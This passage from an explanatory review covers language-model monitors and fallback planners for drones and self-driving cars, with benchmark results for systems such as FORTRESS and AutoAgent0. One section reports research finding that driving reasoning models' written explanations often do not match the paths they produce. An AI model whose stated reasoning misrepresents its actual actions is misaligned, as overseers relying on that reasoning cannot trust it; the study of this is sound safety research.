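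While the slow model runs, the planner has to keep the fallbacks reachable. It computes a path to each one and requires all the paths to share the same movements for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the slow model may take. The robot can therefore still follow any of the paths when the answer arrives.

In an invented example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 60 metres from a shape that may be harmless, and the car can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. If it holds its speed for 1.5 seconds while the language model works, it covers 30 metres and then needs 40 metres to stop, with only 30 left. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared during that time, it covers about 28 metres and can stop in another 29. Gentle braking therefore lets the car stop before the shape if it has to, and delays it only a little if the shape turns out to be a shadow.

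Sinha and colleagues proved that the robot reaches the chosen fallback within a fixed time if at least one fallback is reachable at the start, the answer arrives by the deadline, and the robot moves as its model predicts. In 500 simulated drone flights, their method reached the chosen landing area every time. A planner that kept fallbacks reachable but ignored the delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that looked for a route only after the answer arrived succeeded 15% of the time.

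The 100% figure follows from the design and measures whether the drone reached the place the language model chose, not whether that choice was right. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. The simulation also assumed that an answer takes at most 1.5 seconds, but in the hardware tests GPT-3.5 took an average of 3.1 seconds and GPT-4 took 18.9.

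On the truck and billboard scenes, the fast check caught 95% of anomalies with a large embedding model and 69% with a small one, each with false alarms on 5% of ordinary images. Both tests used corrected object lists. When the check used the object detector's raw output instead, the large model's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%.

A real drone also handled several staged scenes. It went to a second landing box when another drone occupied the first, and hovered in a holding area when both were occupied. When an unfamiliar keyboard lay on the ground nearby, the fast check raised an alarm, but the language model correctly let the drone land. This case is the best argument for having two stages, because a system with only the fast check would have abandoned a safe landing.

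### Preparing the fallback before the alarm

In that design, engineers still had to define the landing areas in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that looks for landing areas during the flight. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs", and a reasoning model lists possible dangers, such as people nearby or high temperatures. FORTRESS stores both the places and the dangers.

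After an alarm, FORTRESS compares the text embedding of each nearby place's description with the embeddings of the listed dangers. It treats a place as unsafe if the description is closer to a danger than descriptions of safe places normally are. A planner then finds a path that avoids the unsafe places. The comparison can detect dangerous combinations. In one test, FORTRESS treated a ladder as safe but a person standing on a ladder as a hazard.

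The table gives the average times on the two drones' onboard computers, including waits for models that run elsewhere. The last column converts each time into the distance a car would travel at 65 mph:

| Step | When it runs | Time | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues: object detector and small embedding model | continuously | 0.05 s | 1.5 m |
| Sinha and colleagues: GPT-3.5 chooses a fallback | after the alarm | 3.1 s | 90 m |
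| FORTRESS: find landing places | before the alarm | 5.8 s | – |
| FORTRESS: list dangers | before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s | – |
| FORTRESS: check for dangers | after the alarm | 0.01 s | 0.3 m |
| FORTRESS: plan a path | after the alarm | 1.3 s | 37 m |

In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS found and followed a safe path to a roof in more than 90% of cases. It failed when there was something dangerous on every roof. A version of the earlier method by Sinha and colleagues avoided collisions but did not account for what the objects were, so it planned paths close to fire engines and a rooftop party. Another method kept away from every object and often found no path.

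On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best version of FORTRESS recognised 82% of unsafe scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of safe ones. This result depended heavily on the embedding model. With two other models, FORTRESS recognised 59% and 51% of unsafe scenes and wrongly flagged 13% and 18% of safe ones.

Ganai and colleagues assume that a separate monitor detects the original problem, so their success rates for FORTRESS leave out missed alarms. The fallback places also have to stay still, which suits a drone looking for a roof better than a car that has to merge into moving traffic.

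### Supervising a complete driving model

By 2026, researchers were testing this kind of supervision on full driving systems. Fail2Drive, a benchmark in CARLA, pairs familiar routes with matching ones that contain rare situations. Without supervision, the driving model SimLingo completed 79% of the familiar routes and 55% of the others, and the more capable BevAD completed 83% and 69%.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a supervisor for existing driving models that does not require retraining them. A separate detector builds a description of the scene, and fixed rules check each proposed path for collisions, lane keeping and progress. If no path passes, the language model Claude Opus 5 chooses a manoeuvre from a small library that includes braking, creeping forward, steering round an obstacle and reversing. The same rules check the new path, and if it fails, the language model tries again. The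 language model is used only when every ordinary path fails, so its delay does not affect most of the drive.

The supervisor raised the success rates of all three driving models paired with it, on both familiar and rare routes. Collisions with pedestrians and animals almost disappeared. Some of those trips ended with the car stopped because no manoeuvre in the library passed the checks. On a second benchmark with more realistic images, success rates also rose, but the ride became less comfortable.

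This is the most complete trial of detection and response on a simulated car, but part of the gain may come from extra training. For Fail2Drive, the researchers gave the detector additional modules trained to find pedestrians and static obstacles. The driving models did not get this training, so these hazards may have been less novel to the detector than to the driving models.

### Driving models that reason in words

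Another approach is to build the reasoning into the driving model. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports that a vision-language-action model scored 8 points higher than SimLingo on a set of rare scenes in closed-loop simulation. The largest gains came in construction zones, at accidents and at blocked junctions, which robotaxis have handled badly on real roads.

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested whether models drive the way their written explanations say they will. They used 1,000 recorded scenes with road closures, accidents, bad weather and other uncommon conditions. In one scene, a model wrote that it would slow down and steer slightly left because part of its lane was closed, but the path it produced went straight on at the same speed.

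They scored paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for expert driving, with 4 for a safe path that ignores the navigation instruction. A small classifier extracted four steering and speed actions from each written explanation and compared them with the path. Wagner and colleagues also removed the reasoning and, separately, used a simple motion model to carry out the written actions. The results for the four models built for driving were:

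| Model | Path score | All written actions carried out | Score without reasoning | Score of the written actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 5.10 | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 3.85 | 4.42 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 3.30 | 3.90 |

Requiring all four actions to match is a strict test. Alpamayo 2 carried out 56% of the individual actions it wrote, so its text was somewhat related to its driving. But removing the reasoning hardly changed any model's path, and turning the Alpamayo models' reasoning into nonsense had only a moderate effect.

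For eight of the ten models that Wagner and colleagues tested, including general-purpose ones, the written actions scored better than the model's own path. They describe this as a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder. The problem resembles that of the robot arms that approached the right object but failed to grasp it, and it suggests that a separate component could use what the model writes. But the description fits some models better than others. Molmo2-ER gained the most, but it had often copied the car's past path as its future one, so almost any sensible path would have been an improvement.

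The two Alpamayo models, which drove best, are the exceptions. Their paths were better than their explanations, so a monitor that relied on the text would often have replaced a good path with a worse one. Their written reasoning was a poor guide to what the car would do, although Wagner and colleagues argue that such reasoning is more useful for checking a model than people assume.

They also conclude that reasoning models handle rare scenes better. All of the four driving models in the table except AutoVLA outscored the two conventional end-to-end networks, which scored 3.29 and 3.52. But the Alpamayo models scored slightly higher without their written reasoning, so their advantage probably comes from something else, such as their training data or size. The test was also open-loop, so the path a model chose did not affect what happened next.

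### Does training on the web only move the limit?

A monitor pretrained on web data can recognise many things that a driving network cannot. A sceptic could object that the monitor will also fail on scenes beyond its own training.

The test scenes were new to the simulated car but may have been familiar to the language model monitoring it. Elhafsi and colleagues took the truck and the billboards from incidents that people had already described online, so the model's training text may have included them. Their prompt also contained a worked example in which a car might mistake a green balloon for a green light, which is close to the problem of the traffic lights on the truck.

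Sinha and colleagues used CLIP, an image model pretrained on pictures and captions from the web, as the fast check. This monitor wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images when its stored examples came from the test routes, and 57% when they came only from other routes. The new streets looked different even though nothing in them was unusual, and CLIP's web pretraining was not enough to prevent these false alarms.

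But it caught 99% of the anomalies on those routes, so most of its errors were false alarms. A monitor that compares scenes with stored examples tends to raise too many alarms in unfamiliar surroundings. A language model asked to classify a scene can make the opposite error and label a strange scene normal, as GPT-4o did with the stop sign. Missing an anomaly is more dangerous because nothing else in the system detects the error.

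The objection is weaker against combinations of familiar things. To recognise that the lights on a truck do not control traffic, a model needs to know about trucks and traffic lights, but its training need not have included the two together. The perfect score with corrected object lists supports this, although the list had to specify that the light was on a truck. The language model cannot reason about something in the scene that the object detector has no phrase for.

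Moving the limit can also prevent many failures. Suppose a driving network mishandles one novel scene every 10,000 miles. If a monitor catches 90% of these in time, the car mishandles one every 100,000 miles. If neither system can handle half of the scenes and the monitor catches 90% of the rest, the car mishandles one about every 18,000 miles. The objection is therefore right that pretraining cannot guarantee safety, but such monitors can still be useful. How useful they are depends on how often they fail in the same scenes as the driving network.

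To measure that overlap, a trial would need hazards chosen only after the monitor's prompt, vocabulary and stored examples were final. It would also need ordinary drives on new routes to count false alarms.
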